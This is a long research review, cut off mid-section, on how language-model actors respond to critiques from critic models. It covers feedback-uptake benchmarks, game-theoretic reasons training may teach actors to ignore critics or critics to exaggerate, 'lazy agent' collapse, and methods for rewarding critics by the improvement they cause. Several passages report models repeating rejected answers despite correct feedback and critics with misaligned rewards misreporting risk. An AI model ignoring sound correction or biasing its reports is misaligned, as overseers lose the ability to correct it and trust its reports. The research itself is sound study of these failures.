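*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* reports a much more favourable result. Its main experiment started with good answers to difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and had a model plant one error in each. The model might swap cause and effect, replace one name with another, reverse a logical condition or drop a crucial detail. In one example, it changed a command to delete inactive users into one that deleted all users. Gemini 3 Flash then revised each answer, fixing 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without.

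The feedback in that comparison included instructions for fixing the error. In a smaller test, Gemini fixed 92.8% of errors when the feedback only described the problem, and 89.7% when it only indicated that there was one. A small model, Qwen3-8B, gained much more from full feedback, going from 42.7% to 77.9%. With feedback from real conversations, Gemini went from 70% to 89%, though human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic judge on that material.

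The results of the two studies conflict less than they seem to. *Feedback Friction* withheld the answer, whereas the best feedback in the other study practically contained it. Adding a missing condition to a command is easier than finding an olympiad proof after learning that step three fails. Gemini 3 Flash is also newer than any of the actors Jiang and colleagues tested. The headline figures measure different things, since 95.6% is a share of all errors and the 63% to 100% is a share of those that survived ten rounds. Maverick eventually got 96.5% of GPQA right with the strongest feedback, which suggests that it resisted correction much less than the 63% to 100% range implies.

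*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also one of the actors in *Feedback Friction*. It used 1,000 problems from 11 fields, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. Claude met every requirement on 8.4% of the problems at first, and on 10.7% after five turns of revising without feedback. When it received feedback listing the requirements it had missed, the figure reached 93.3%. So a model that had looked resistant in *Feedback Friction* followed nearly all criticism that specified what the answer needed.

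Model strength doesn't explain everything, though. GPT-5 started at 27.5%, far ahead of Claude 3.7, but reached only 79.0% with the same kind of feedback. When Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole checklist without telling it which items it had missed, its score after five turns rose from 31.3% to 75.8%, so much of its trouble was in knowing what to fix.

Checking whether a particular fault is gone is a safer measure of uptake than asking which version is better. In the user-feedback study, when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the planted error, a strong judge preferred that revision just 54.6% of the time for Gemini. Improvements in style seem to have influenced its choices.

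### Newer models

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating *Feedback Friction* with newer models. It gave 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, several attempts at tasks from existing benchmarks, with feedback after each failure.

On 30 instruction-following tasks, seven models succeeded 93% to 100% of the time within five attempts when feedback showed them which requirements they had failed. With five separate attempts and no feedback, they succeeded 50% to 83% of the time. But on tasks that required specialised knowledge and had many requirements, no model got past 50%, even with a critic that knew the grading criteria. Opus 4.7 still improved greatly on these tasks, having started at zero.

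On those harder tasks, actors eventually fixed 73.8% of the requirements they had first failed if the critic had seen the grading criteria, and 36.8% if it hadn't. Actors that started afresh with no feedback fixed 36.5%. Ignoring a critic that hadn't seen the criteria would therefore have made almost no difference to an actor's results, so low uptake of that critic's feedback would not be evidence of a flaw in the actor.

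Yen and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 compare revisions with the feedback that prompted them. Of 842 revisions, 22% addressed none of the feedback, 34% some of it and 44% all of it. These figures are approximate, since a second Claude model gave the same label in 80% of the cases it checked. On coding tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the code that had just failed, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash.

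Even revisions that addressed every point in the critique often failed, because they broke something else. GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast for ethical problems while meeting 18 requirements. Its five drafts failed four, three, two, one and one of these requirements. The last draft finally flagged a damaging generalisation about a group, but it also offered to rewrite material that should have been escalated, which broke a requirement that the previous two drafts had met. That draft would have scored well on a measure of how closely a revision follows the critique.

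So the friction remains, but its extent now depends heavily on the model and on what the critic knows. Nobody seems to have repeated the original nine tasks with newer models, which would show more directly how much has changed.

### Unwilling or unable

*Feedback Friction* can't fully separate actors that discount a critique from actors that accept it but can't carry it out. The prompt for o4-mini had one label for problems beyond the model's knowledge and another for models that fail "to incorporate feedback properly". The second label fits both an actor that refuses to make the repair and one that tries and fails. The actor's prompt also left out the fact that the feedback came from a model that had seen the answer, so an actor that doubted the feedback had no way to know how reliable it was.

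Models are clearly often unable to correct their answers. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, studied cases where models changed an answer after seeing other models' answers or reviewing their own. The new answer was wrong 53% to 94% of the time, depending on the model, method and benchmark. No reliable critic told these models what to fix, so the result mostly shows that willingness to change an answer isn't enough. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, correctly told models that an answer was wrong. Some models then found the right answer more often than random reshuffling would have, and others less often.

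Other failures are hard to explain by a lack of skill. GPQA questions have four options, so an actor that never repeated a rejected option would be right by the fourth attempt. Jiang and colleagues found that models often kept returning to one or two options on multiple-choice questions, even after the feedback had ruled them out. In one of Yen and colleagues' coding tasks, the instructions omitted a function's name, but the feedback showed which name the tests called. Claude Sonnet 4.6 renamed its function and passed. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted the same code twice, then remarked on the mismatch, blamed a copying error in the task and kept the old name. It was right about the task, but its code could not pass the tests without the new name.

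An actor that repeats a mistake after correct criticism isn't necessarily rejecting the criticism. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models often repeat a failed command because its text is in the transcript. Before the failure, none of the six models' most likely outputs matched the command. Afterwards, 19% of them matched it exactly. Most of the effect came from the command's presence in the transcript, regardless of the error message's content. Deleting the failed command might therefore help such an actor more than a more persuasive critique would. But deleting history can make larger models perform worse. When Yen and colleagues replaced earlier attempts with a summary, success fell by 14.4 points on a medical benchmark and hardly changed on coding.

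Chance also affects whether an actor acts on correct criticism. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), a paper on building web pages, describes a critique that correctly pointed out that a control wasn't connected to its function. One revision still didn't connect them and failed, while another revision made from the same critique did and passed. A single failed revision therefore doesn't show that an actor can't make the repair, or that it has rejected the advice.

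### Separating refusal from inability

A better experiment would start with wrong drafts and critiques that people have checked. It would give the actor each draft many times under four conditions:

| What the actor receives | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A request to try again, with no critique | How often a second try is enough |
| The critique as advice, with the critic's track record | How often the actor makes the repair when it is free to decline |
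| The same critique as an order to make the change | Whether the actor can make the repair |
| Its own draft and a finished repair, unlabelled and in random order | Whether the actor thinks the repair is better |

Suppose there are 100 wrong drafts, and the actor usually fixes 20 on a second try, 50 when given the critique as advice and 80 when ordered to follow it. It probably can't fix the 20 that stay wrong even under orders. It fixes 30 drafts only when ordered to. If it prefers its own draft in 25 of those, it probably disagrees with the critique. In the other five it recognises the better version but doesn't produce it when free to decline, which is a failure to follow through.

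*DistressBench* (2026) has already used a version of the last condition, without a critic. It asked 22 models to choose, blind, between their own reply to a person in crisis and one that met a requirement theirs had missed. It then revealed the requirement and asked which reply met it. In cases that accounted for 85% of the lost marks, the model could identify the reply that met the requirement but hadn't preferred it. Cases where the model couldn't tell the replies apart accounted for only about 4% of the lost marks. Most of the failures came from the model having a different view of what makes a good reply, and in some cases that view may have been the better one.

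The experiment would also need correct drafts and unsound critiques, so that giving in to a critic's mistakes or to a wrong majority doesn't count as success. An order to comply might also make the actor work harder, so the 30 cases would be an upper estimate of how many repairs it was declining to make.

The experiment is worth running because the two failures need different remedies. An actor that disagrees with sound critiques needs better reasons or better evidence that the critic is reliable. If the actor fails to fix the error even when told to follow the critique, it needs more skill or a critique that spells out the repair. Training it to defer more would mainly make it spoil more correct drafts.

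## How training can teach an actor to ignore its critic

The actors in the previous section had fixed weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), so any resistance they showed to critiques was there before the test began. But developers can also train an actor by reinforcement learning while it receives critiques. Such an actor could respond to critiques at first and then learn to ignore them, because none of its reward during training depended on them.

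### A game in which ignoring the critic is stable

Suppose an actor must choose between actions A and B, each of which is right half the time. Only the critic observes which one is right. The critic sends one of two signals, the actor chooses, and both receive a reward of 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the critic uses one signal for A and the other for B, and the actor follows them, both earn 1 every time.

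Now suppose the critic picks its signals at random and the actor ignores them. Both earn 0.5 on average. Neither can do better by changing alone, because the signals contain no information for the actor to use, and the actor would ignore accurate signals if the critic started sending them. So this is also an equilibrium, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses this game to explain why trained agents sometimes leave a communication channel unused. In these cases, training has found a stable outcome, but the wrong one. The agents need something to steer them towards the other equilibrium, which a larger vocabulary or a better optimiser won't do.

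Unlike the pair in this game, a language-model critic and its actor can both use English before they are trained together, so a message such as "Step four opens a file that step two deleted" already has a meaning. They are therefore unlikely to start out babbling, but they might drift into it if the critic's messages stay uninformative for long enough.

The better the actor does without the critic, the harder babbling is to escape. If actions A and B are equally likely to be right, a critic that is right 51% of the time is already worth following. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) points out that this changes when one action is clearly best without communication. Suppose A is right 80% of the time, and the critic names the right action 70% of the time. Over 100 rounds, the critic names B correctly 14 times and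 wrongly 24 times, so the actor should choose A even when the critic names B.

The actor is therefore right to ignore this critic until the critic's accuracy passes 80%. But while the actor ignores it, the critic gets no extra reward for improving from 70% to 75%, so it loses the incentive that might have made it worth heeding. The problem gets worse as actors improve, unless the critic gives reasons they can check.

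Reinforcement learning often includes a small reward for random behaviour, to encourage exploration. Eccles and colleagues note that this reward worsens the problem by pushing an ignored critic's output further towards noise.

### When the critic wants something different

So far, the critic and actor have shared a goal. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an adviser can communicate when its goal differs from the decision-maker's. Suppose the critic knows how risky a plan is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The actor chooses how much checking to do, on the same scale, and wants the amount to match the risk. The critic wants 0.1 more checking than the actor does.

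The critic won't keep reporting the exact risk. If the actor believed its reports, the critic would report a risk of 0.5 when the true risk was 0.4, to get the amount of checking it wants. The actor would learn to adjust the reports downward, and the critic would learn to exaggerate more. In the most informative equilibrium, the critic reveals only whether the risk is below or above 0.3, and the actor sets its checking level to 0.15 or 0.65, the average risk in each range. When the risk is exactly 0.3, the critic wants a level of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting the range.

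More generally, if the critic wants *b* more than the actor does, the number of ranges it can distinguish in equilibrium is at most the largest whole number *N* for which

$$2bN(N-1) < 1$$

Garrido-Merchán calculates that this allows three ranges when *b* is 0.05, two when it is 0.1 and one when it is 0.25. With one range, the critic is babbling, however large its vocabulary.

A critic that is rewarded for every fault it reports and never penalized for false alarms would have roughly this kind of bias. Garrido-Merchán's remedies are to align the rewards, make messages costly, or have one side commit to a policy in advance. A developer can do the last of these by freezing the critic's weights, although *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) warns that a frozen critic becomes less useful as the actor changes.

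### Positive listening

An informative critic may still have no effect. According to Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, Lowe and colleagues showed in 2019 that agents can learn to send informative signals without learning to respond to them. The term for responding is positive listening. In its simplest form, an agent is listening if

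$$\pi(o, m) \neq \pi(o, \varnothing)$$

Here π is the agent's policy (how it behaves), *o* is what it observes, *m* is the critic's message and ∅ is no message. A calendar agent is ignoring its critic if it is equally likely to book Friday whether or not the critic sends a message that a guest is on leave.

An actor would pass this test even if it did the opposite of whatever the critic advised, or reworked its plan whenever any message arrived. Cope and Schoots also define a stricter version, which compares the agent's response to one message with its responses to others.

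Zhang and Emu (2026) made a similar comparison with language models in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*. They gave the receiving model the right message, no message, or a message that the sender had produced for a different problem. On school arithmetic, the right message lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B by one percentage point compared with no message, and the wrong message lowered it by 6.2 points. The 5.2-point difference shows that the model was using the content, which we could not have learned from the one-point drop alone, but having a message at all made it less accurate. These models exchanged internal states instead of text, so the numbers may not apply to critiques. But a developer can easily use the same method by sending an actor a critique of a different plan.

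Eccles and colleagues turned positive listening into something an agent can train on. They added this term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$L = -\sum_a \left|\,\pi(a \mid x) - \bar{\pi}(a \mid x')\,\right|$$

In this formula, *a* is an action, *x* is everything the listener has observed, including messages, and *x′* is the same history without them. The second policy, π̄, is an estimate of the listener's average behavior when the messages are hidden. Suppose that without a message the calendar agent would book Friday with probability 0.8 and Monday with probability 0.2, and the critique changes these to 0.3 and 0.7. Each probability moves by 0.5, so the loss is −1. If the critique changed nothing, the loss would be 0.

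A second term encouraged the speaker to send different messages in different situations. In one test, the speaker and listener each saw a handwritten digit, and the listener had to name the sum. In another, agents searched for treasure on a grid. The added terms helped communication develop more easily in the first task and more consistently in the second.

Eccles and colleagues warn that most ways of reacting to messages make an agent perform worse. The listening term is meant only to start communication by getting the listener to respond to the speaker, so that the ordinary reward can then favour useful messages. If a developer relied on the term to make an actor heed its critic, it would reward the actor as much for giving in to a bad critique as for accepting a good one. Language models already give in too easily in some settings. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026)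 looked at cases where an agent would have been right without a message from another agent. A wrong message changed the answer in up to 32% of them, and in 94% of the harmful cases that the researchers audited, the agent had copied the specific wrong answer. It would be safer to use the term only with critiques that people have checked.

### Whether learning escapes from babbling

Learning agents may quickly leave an equilibrium that exists in theory. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied this in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, using an adviser that learns by reinforcement and a decision maker that always gives the best response to the adviser's current behaviour. The adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to the decision maker, which tries to guess the number.

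When the adviser and the decision maker both want an accurate guess, babbling does not last. Suppose that by chance the adviser sends one message slightly more often when the number is high. The decision maker learns to answer that message with a slightly higher guess. The adviser then gets a slightly larger reward for sending the message when the number is high, so it sends it more often in those cases, and the message gradually acquires a meaning. Calvano and colleagues started 1,000 simulated runs from babbling, with 21 possible numbers. Every run ended with at least 98% of the benefit that full information would have brought.

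When the two sides' goals conflicted, the adviser kept changing its messages as it tried to exaggerate, and never settled on a stable set. Yet in the simulations both sides did better than in the best equilibrium Crawford and Sobel's theory allows. The formula for *N* therefore limits how much agents can communicate in a stable equilibrium, but agents that keep learning can communicate more.

These results depend on the decision maker keeping up with the adviser. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that if the decision maker adapted more slowly, communication might become less informative and could even turn into babbling. An actor that needs many training examples to change its behaviour may be closer to that case, especially if the critic is learning at the same time. Updating the actor more often than the critic might help.

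The escape also seems to rely on guesses that can shift gradually. A decision maker with slightly better information can raise its guess from 0.50 to 0.51, and this small change rewards the adviser. But an actor that must choose between A and B at odds of 80 to 20 will keep choosing A until the critic is quite accurate, so the critic gets no reward for its first improvements.

### Learning which advisers to ignore

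Training can also teach an agent which messages it should ignore. In *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play Pommerman, a game involving bombs, with help from four advisers. In one experiment, the best adviser could teach every skill needed to win, while the worst suggested random moves.

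The agent estimated both how good each action was and how well things went when it followed each adviser. In unfamiliar situations, it gave a lot of weight to agreement among advisers. As a situation became familiar, it increasingly followed the adviser with the best record there. Over 50,000 training games, it came to rely more on the good advisers than on the poor ones. It then played 1,000 games without advice and won more often than agents trained by five existing methods.

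Here the agent has learned from experience to disregard advice, and has good reason to. In another experiment, each adviser could teach only one skill and gave almost random advice about everything else. The agent again did better than the other methods, although an adviser's overall reputation would have been little use to it. An AI critic may be just as uneven, for example excellent at spotting arithmetic errors but poor at judging whether an email sounds rude, so an actor would benefit from keeping a separate record of the critic's accuracy for each kind of objection.

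The advisers in these experiments didn't learn, so the agent never had to notice that a bad one had improved. The training schedule also reduced the agent's use of advice to zero, however good the advice was. The researchers therefore imposed the agent's independence at the end, and the agent learned only how to choose among advisers along the way.

Language models may be worse at this kind of learning. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) had a language-model agent choose repeatedly between two peers with unknown success rates, and found that these agents explore too little. If a critic is right 80% of the time, there is still a one in five chance that its first critique is wrong, and an actor that gave up on it then would never discover how good it was. It may therefore help to keep sending an actor critiques even when it isn't acting on them, so that it can compare them with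 what happens later.

### The reasoner that stopped questioning its planner

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to solve mathematics problems by playing two roles, each with its own prompt. The planner breaks the problem into steps and monitors progress, and the reasoner carries out the steps and reports back. They take turns until the planner declares the problem finished. The only reward depends on the final answer, and every turn gets the same credit for it.

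The researchers measured how much a message mattered by blocking the model's attention to it. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier text when predicting what comes next, so blocking attention to one message hides it while leaving the rest of the conversation in place. If the model's predictions for the following message barely change, the hidden message had little influence.

Before training, the planner and the reasoner both had substantial influence. During training, the reasoner's influence rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. The reasoner had started to copy or summarise what the planner wrote, or to return a blank message. Zhang and colleagues call an agent that behaves this way a "lazy agent".

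Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it, a difference of three problems. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 50.2% to 52.0%. But the same model averaged 55.1% when it trained alone, which is better evidence than the MATH500 drop that adding a second role to talk to hurt its training.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which averages over the turns in a conversation so that long conversations don't count for more than short ones. Suppose two conversations begin identically and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short conversation and 1/6 in the long one. They prove that a turn in the short conversation then has a bigger effect on the model, unless the unweighted update from the long one is at least three times as large.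 A blank reply tends to shorten the conversation, so training can favour it. As this explanation predicts, conversations with a lazy agent had fewer turns early in training.

The argument has a gap, however. The same averaging should also increase the penalty for a short conversation that ends in a wrong answer, which would discourage laziness whenever it causes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues write that short failures receive a smaller penalty, but their theorem implies the opposite. The experimental evidence is stronger. When they restored the averaging in their improved method, accuracy on a set of olympiad problems fell from 52.3% to 47.9%.

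The simplest remedy was a prompt that told the reasoner never to give trivial replies, which raised accuracy on MATH500 from 74.4% to 75.6%. The full method removes the averaging and adds a reward for influence. To keep one odd phrasing from distorting the influence score, it averages the score over similar messages from other attempts. The reasoner can also discard its earlier work and start again, and it earns a reward if this makes a right final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. With all these changes, the pair averaged 58.4% on the seven benchmarks, more than the model that trained alone. Accuracy on the olympiad problems fell to 45.3% without the influence reward and to 50.6% without restarts.

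In this study the reasoner stopped questioning the planner, so the study shows a loss of dissent rather than an actor ignoring its critic. If either role resembled a critic, it was the planner, whose prompt told it to reflect on intermediate results and backtrack when necessary, and the planner became more influential. The influence score alone couldn't have distinguished lost dissent from ignored criticism, because a blank message and an ignored one can both score close to zero, so someone also has to read the messages. A high score doesn't mean that a message was helpful either, since a misleading message can also have a lot of influence.

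Shared rewards may be part of the cause. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists free-riding under a shared reward as a recurring failure. But separate rewards can be worse. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) gave each of four small language models a private number, and the team succeeded if any model submitted the full list in order. With a shared reward, teams succeeded 93% of the time. When each model was rewarded only for its own correct list, sending its number helped only the others. The models increasingly waited to read the others' numbers, many stopped sending their own, and teams succeeded 13% of the time.

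The difference may be that no model in this game could succeed without the others' messages, whereas the planner in the mathematics study could often solve the problem by itself. If so, a shared reward will keep a critic and actor communicating only where the actor regularly needs help. That is a concern for critics of strong actors, whose plans mostly succeed without a critic's help. Jha and colleagues trained each version only once, though, so their results may not be typical.

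### Evidence from language-model actors

There is little direct evidence that language-model actors learn to ignore a critic. The closest result comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*. They trained a model by reinforcement learning with one attempt per problem, then told it to try again whenever it was wrong. In about 70% of the cases where the model failed five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

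Unlike the resistance in *Feedback Friction*, some of this stubbornness clearly came from training. Liu and colleagues also compared models before and after reinforcement learning, and the share of new answers fell from 38.0% to 15.4% in one small model and from 78.0% to 65.7% in a much larger one trained by a different method.

But these models hadn't learned that feedback was useless, since their training contained no feedback. Liu and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning on single attempts concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and feedback doesn't change that, two attempts will both produce that answer 81% of the time. "Try again" also contains no reasons, so an actor that ignored it might still respond to a critique that does. When the researchers included "try again" in the training, accuracy over several turns improved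 by up to 14%, which suggests that even basic practice with feedback helps. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) describes a similar tendency for a model's first answer to persist as new information arrives. Its remedy is also further training, guided by the model's answers to fully stated problems.

Some research on critics can't detect learned discounting because it doesn't train the actor. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), for example, trains a critic on how well a frozen actor does after receiving its advice. Freezing the actor prevents it from learning to ignore the critic, but also from learning to use the critic better.

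A more direct test would be to save copies of an actor at intervals while it trains with a critic, then give each copy the same flawed drafts. Each draft would come with a sound critique, an unsound one, a critique of a different draft, or no critique. If the actor were learning to discount its critic, the difference between its responses to the sound critique and to the critique of a different draft would shrink in later copies. The drafts have to stay the same because an improving actor has less to correct in its own work.

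## Rewarding a critic for the improvement it causes

An actor that trains alongside an unhelpful critic is right to learn to ignore it. One way to keep a critic influential is therefore to train it until its advice is worth taking. A developer could reward the critic for critiques that look good, for good final results, or for improvements that its critiques caused.

Imagine that an actor has written a report on a town's buses. The summary gives passenger numbers as up 12%, but the table below it has them down 12%. Critique X asks for a comparison with three similar towns, a section on what passengers want and a costed recommendation. Critique Y asks the actor to make the report clearer and more accurate. Critique Z points out that the summary contradicts the table. The actor revises the draft ten times with each critique and ten times with none:

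| Critique | How it looks to a judge | Revisions that fix the mistake | Difference from no critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4 of 10 | |
| X | Excellent | 3 of 10 | −1 |
| Y | Vague | 4 of 10 | 0 |
| Z | Good but narrow | 9 of 10 | +5 |

Rewarding critiques for looking good favours X, which asks for data the actor doesn't have and distracts it from the mistake. Rewarding the final result is better, but if the reward depends on a single revision, Y has a 40% chance of getting full credit for a repair the actor would have made anyway. Only the last column measures each critique's effect.

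With enough revisions, though, rewarding the final result would also favour Z. All three critiques are about the same draft, so subtracting the four successes that happen without a critique lowers every score equally and leaves their order unchanged. The final result is misleading mainly when a developer compares critiques of different drafts, some of which are easier to fix, or has too few revisions to average out luck.

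### Sixteen critiques from the same point

*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, by Polezhaev and colleagues, applies this kind of comparison to agents in the middle of a task. Their method is called Caddie. On MuSiQue, a set of questions whose answers require combining two to four pieces of evidence, it works as follows:

1. The actor, a small model called Qwen3-4B whose weights stay fixed, starts searching for evidence.
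2. The training program pauses it at a random point in its first ten steps.
3. The critic, which starts out as a copy of the same model, reads everything so far and writes 16 critiques, each with an analysis and some advice.
4. Sixteen copies of the actor continue from that point to the end of the task, each with a different critique.
5. A critique earns 1 if its copy of the actor answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't.
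6. The program makes critiques that scored above the group's average more likely in future, and the others less likely.

The size of the adjustment in the last step depends on

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is the critique's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If four of the 16 copies succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so a successful critique gets +1.73 and an unsuccessful one −0.58. If all of them succeed or all fail, the comparison contains no information and the program discards it.

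Nobody has to write example critiques or label the step where the actor went wrong. One continuation per critique is a noisy measure, because an actor can succeed despite bad advice, but the noise should average out over many comparisons. Polezhaev and colleagues found similar final performance with one and five continuations per critique. They also tried subtracting the success rate without a critique, and rewarding the difference between paired runs with and without one. Neither was clearly better, but they tracked progress on only 20 questions, too few to detect a modest difference.

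The trained critic raised the actor's success on MuSiQue from 21.6% to 46.9% when the actor searched a set of 20 passages. An untrained copy of the critic raised it to 23.3%, and Kimi K3, a much larger model, raised it to 29.1% when prompted to act as critic. On ALFWorld's household tasks, a critic trained the same way raised success from 23.8% to 49.7%, while the untrained one lowered it to 20.2%.

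A critic might only be making up for an actor's lack of training. To test this, Polezhaev and colleagues first trained the actor on MuSiQue until it stopped improving, at 49.7%, which was slightly better than the untrained actor did with its critic. A critic trained with this stronger actor then raised success to 63.6%. (The critic trained with the original actor managed only 51.7%.)

The critic also helped actors it hadn't trained with. Success rose from 28.4% to 41.6% for Qwen3-30B, from 46.6% to 55.9% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 38.6% to 51.0% for Kimi K3. Advice from another copy of itself lowered Kimi K3's success to 30.2%, so a strong model isn't necessarily a good critic, even of its own work.

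Transfer was less reliable elsewhere. When actors searched Wikipedia instead of the supplied passages, the critic trained for that setting raised success by less than a point for both of the larger Qwen models. On DeepDive, a set of difficult web-search questions, the critic trained on supplied passages lowered Qwen3.8-27B's success from 48.8% to 44.5%, though a drop that small could be chance. Transfer may be hard partly because actors need different advice. The small Qwen model tended to stop searching too early and benefited most from suggestions about what to look for. The larger one tended to keep searching after it had enough evidence and benefited most from being told to answer.

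Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support for training on outcomes. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, they trained a small model to advise GPT-4.1 mini on tax calculations, using only the correctness of the final answer as the reward. Before training, the advice lowered accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%, so GPT-4.1 mini would have done better to ignore it. After training, the advice raised accuracy to 76.8%, and the same advisor raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test set had only 25 tax problems, so the exact gains are uncertain.

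### Why success after asking proves little

In most of the Caddie tests, the actor decided when to ask for a critique, up to three times per task. In all six combinations of actor and task that Polezhaev and colleagues compared, attempts with a critique succeeded more often than attempts at the same tasks without a critic. They point out that this doesn't show the critiques caused the success.

A useless critic could produce the same pattern. Suppose an actor finds the key passage in half its attempts at a question. It succeeds 80% of the time when it finds the passage and 20% when it doesn't, so its average without a critic is 50%. Suppose it then gets a critic that always replies "Carry on", and requests a critique only to check its answer after finding the passage. The attempts with a critique will succeed 80% of the time, 30 points above the average without a critic, although the critique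 changed nothing. An actor that requests critiques only when it is stuck will bias the comparison the other way and make a good critic look bad.

The comparison between the trained critic and its untrained copy is much better evidence. It includes every attempt, whether or not the actor asked for help, and the actor knew it had a critic in both conditions. The gap between 46.9% and 23.3% is therefore hard to explain except by the critic's training. To measure the effect of a single critique, a developer could wait until the actor asks for one and then decide at random whether to deliver it.

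Letting the actor choose when to get a critique is useful in practice because the best moment is hard to predict. In one test with a fixed schedule, moving the critique from the third step to the fourth raised success from 17.8% to 30.9%. On an airline task, advice at the second step could stop the actor from pursuing the wrong database entry, but advice at the third step could arrive after the actor had committed to that entry.

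### When no answer key exists

Caddie needs a final result that a program can score, which a short story doesn't have. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, address this with a reward called TAISCORE. A judge model reads the instructions, the first draft, the critique and the revision together, and gives four scores from 1 to 10:

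- critique quality: whether the critique is accurate, specific, important and possible to act on
- critique adherence: whether the revision follows the critique
- targeted gain: whether the revision improves the thing that the critique was about
- faithfulness: whether the critique and the revision still fit the original instructions

The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward. Writing the four earlier scores first makes the judge consider each question before it decides, but they aren't added up. As in Caddie, the critic's critiques are compared with each other. It writes four critiques of the same draft, and the same actor revises the draft with each one.

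Critique adherence is a graded measure of uptake. Kim and colleagues used it to test whether uptake depends more on the critic or on the actor. On 1,000 writing tasks, they swapped a smaller critic for a larger one while keeping the draft and the actor the same, then swapped the actor while keeping the draft and the critique the same. These are the average changes, on a ten-point scale, across several pairs of models:

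| | Critique quality | Critique adherence | Improvement in the writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic, same actor | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Larger actor, same critique | Same critique | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

Larger critics wrote critiques that the judge rated more highly, but actors didn't follow them more closely. Larger actors made much better use of the same critique. Kim and colleagues conclude that a critique's usefulness depends on the actor using it.

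The second row supports this well, but the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. The larger critics' critiques were at most a third of a point better, so the test doesn't show what a much better critique would do. The writing also improved slightly with the larger critic in every comparison, even when adherence fell.

In one example, the higher-rated critique got less uptake. The smaller critic recommended that the actor add a former rival to its martial-arts story and give the mentor a bigger part. The actor mostly did this and scored 8.75 for adherence. The larger critic recommended coordinated changes to the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. The judge rated this critique higher, at 9.00 against 8.33, but the actor made only a few isolated changes and scored 3.50 for adherence. Kim and colleagues chose cases because they had this pattern,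 so the example doesn't show how common it is. Here the actor seems to have been unable to make the changes, and a developer who looked only at uptake could mistake that for discounting.

They then trained a critic with TAISCORE and compared it with the much larger gpt-oss-120B. The trained critic has 8 billion weights and the other about 120 billion. The same 8-billion-weight actor revised the same drafts, which had an average score of 72.33 on WritingBench, with different kinds of feedback:

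| Feedback | Score after revision |
|---|---|
| None, just a request to improve the draft | 73.30 |
| Generic advice | 73.34 |
| A trained critic's critique of a different draft | 72.88 |
| gpt-oss-120B's critique | 73.82 |
| Critic trained on how good its critiques look | 74.23 |
| Critic trained on whether the revision is better | 74.44 |
| Critic trained with TAISCORE | 75.11 |

Revisions guided by the large model's critiques scored only about half a point higher than a second try without a critique, while those guided by the small trained critic scored 1.8 points higher. Revisions based on a critique of a different draft scored lower than those made without one, so the actor must have been using the critiques' content. Kim and colleagues also trained actors on revisions made with each critic. In a blind comparison on 50 writing tasks, people preferred the writing of the actor trained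 with the TAISCORE critic in 35 cases and the writing of the one trained with gpt-oss-120B in 7.

TAISCORE's advantage over rewarding the better revision was smaller, at 0.67 points. Some of it may come from TAISCORE's ten-point scale, which can separate the four critiques more finely. The simpler reward had only three values (worse, equal and better), so several critiques would often tie.

TAISCORE also doesn't fully measure what the critique caused, because the judge never sees what the actor would have written without it. If critique Z leads the actor to correct the bus report, TAISCORE gives it the same credit whether the actor would have caught the mistake on its own in 10% of revisions or in 90%. A critic could therefore score highly by suggesting improvements the actor was about to make. Giving the judge a revision made without any critique would help, but it would require one more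 revision per draft.

### A critic that can't tell right from wrong

Rewarding improvement can go wrong even when the answers are easy to check. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics for mathematics problems with three different rewards. The first depended on whether the revised answer was right. The second was +1 if the revision corrected a wrong answer, −1 if it made a right answer wrong, and 0 otherwise. The third was 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 if the final answer was wrong.

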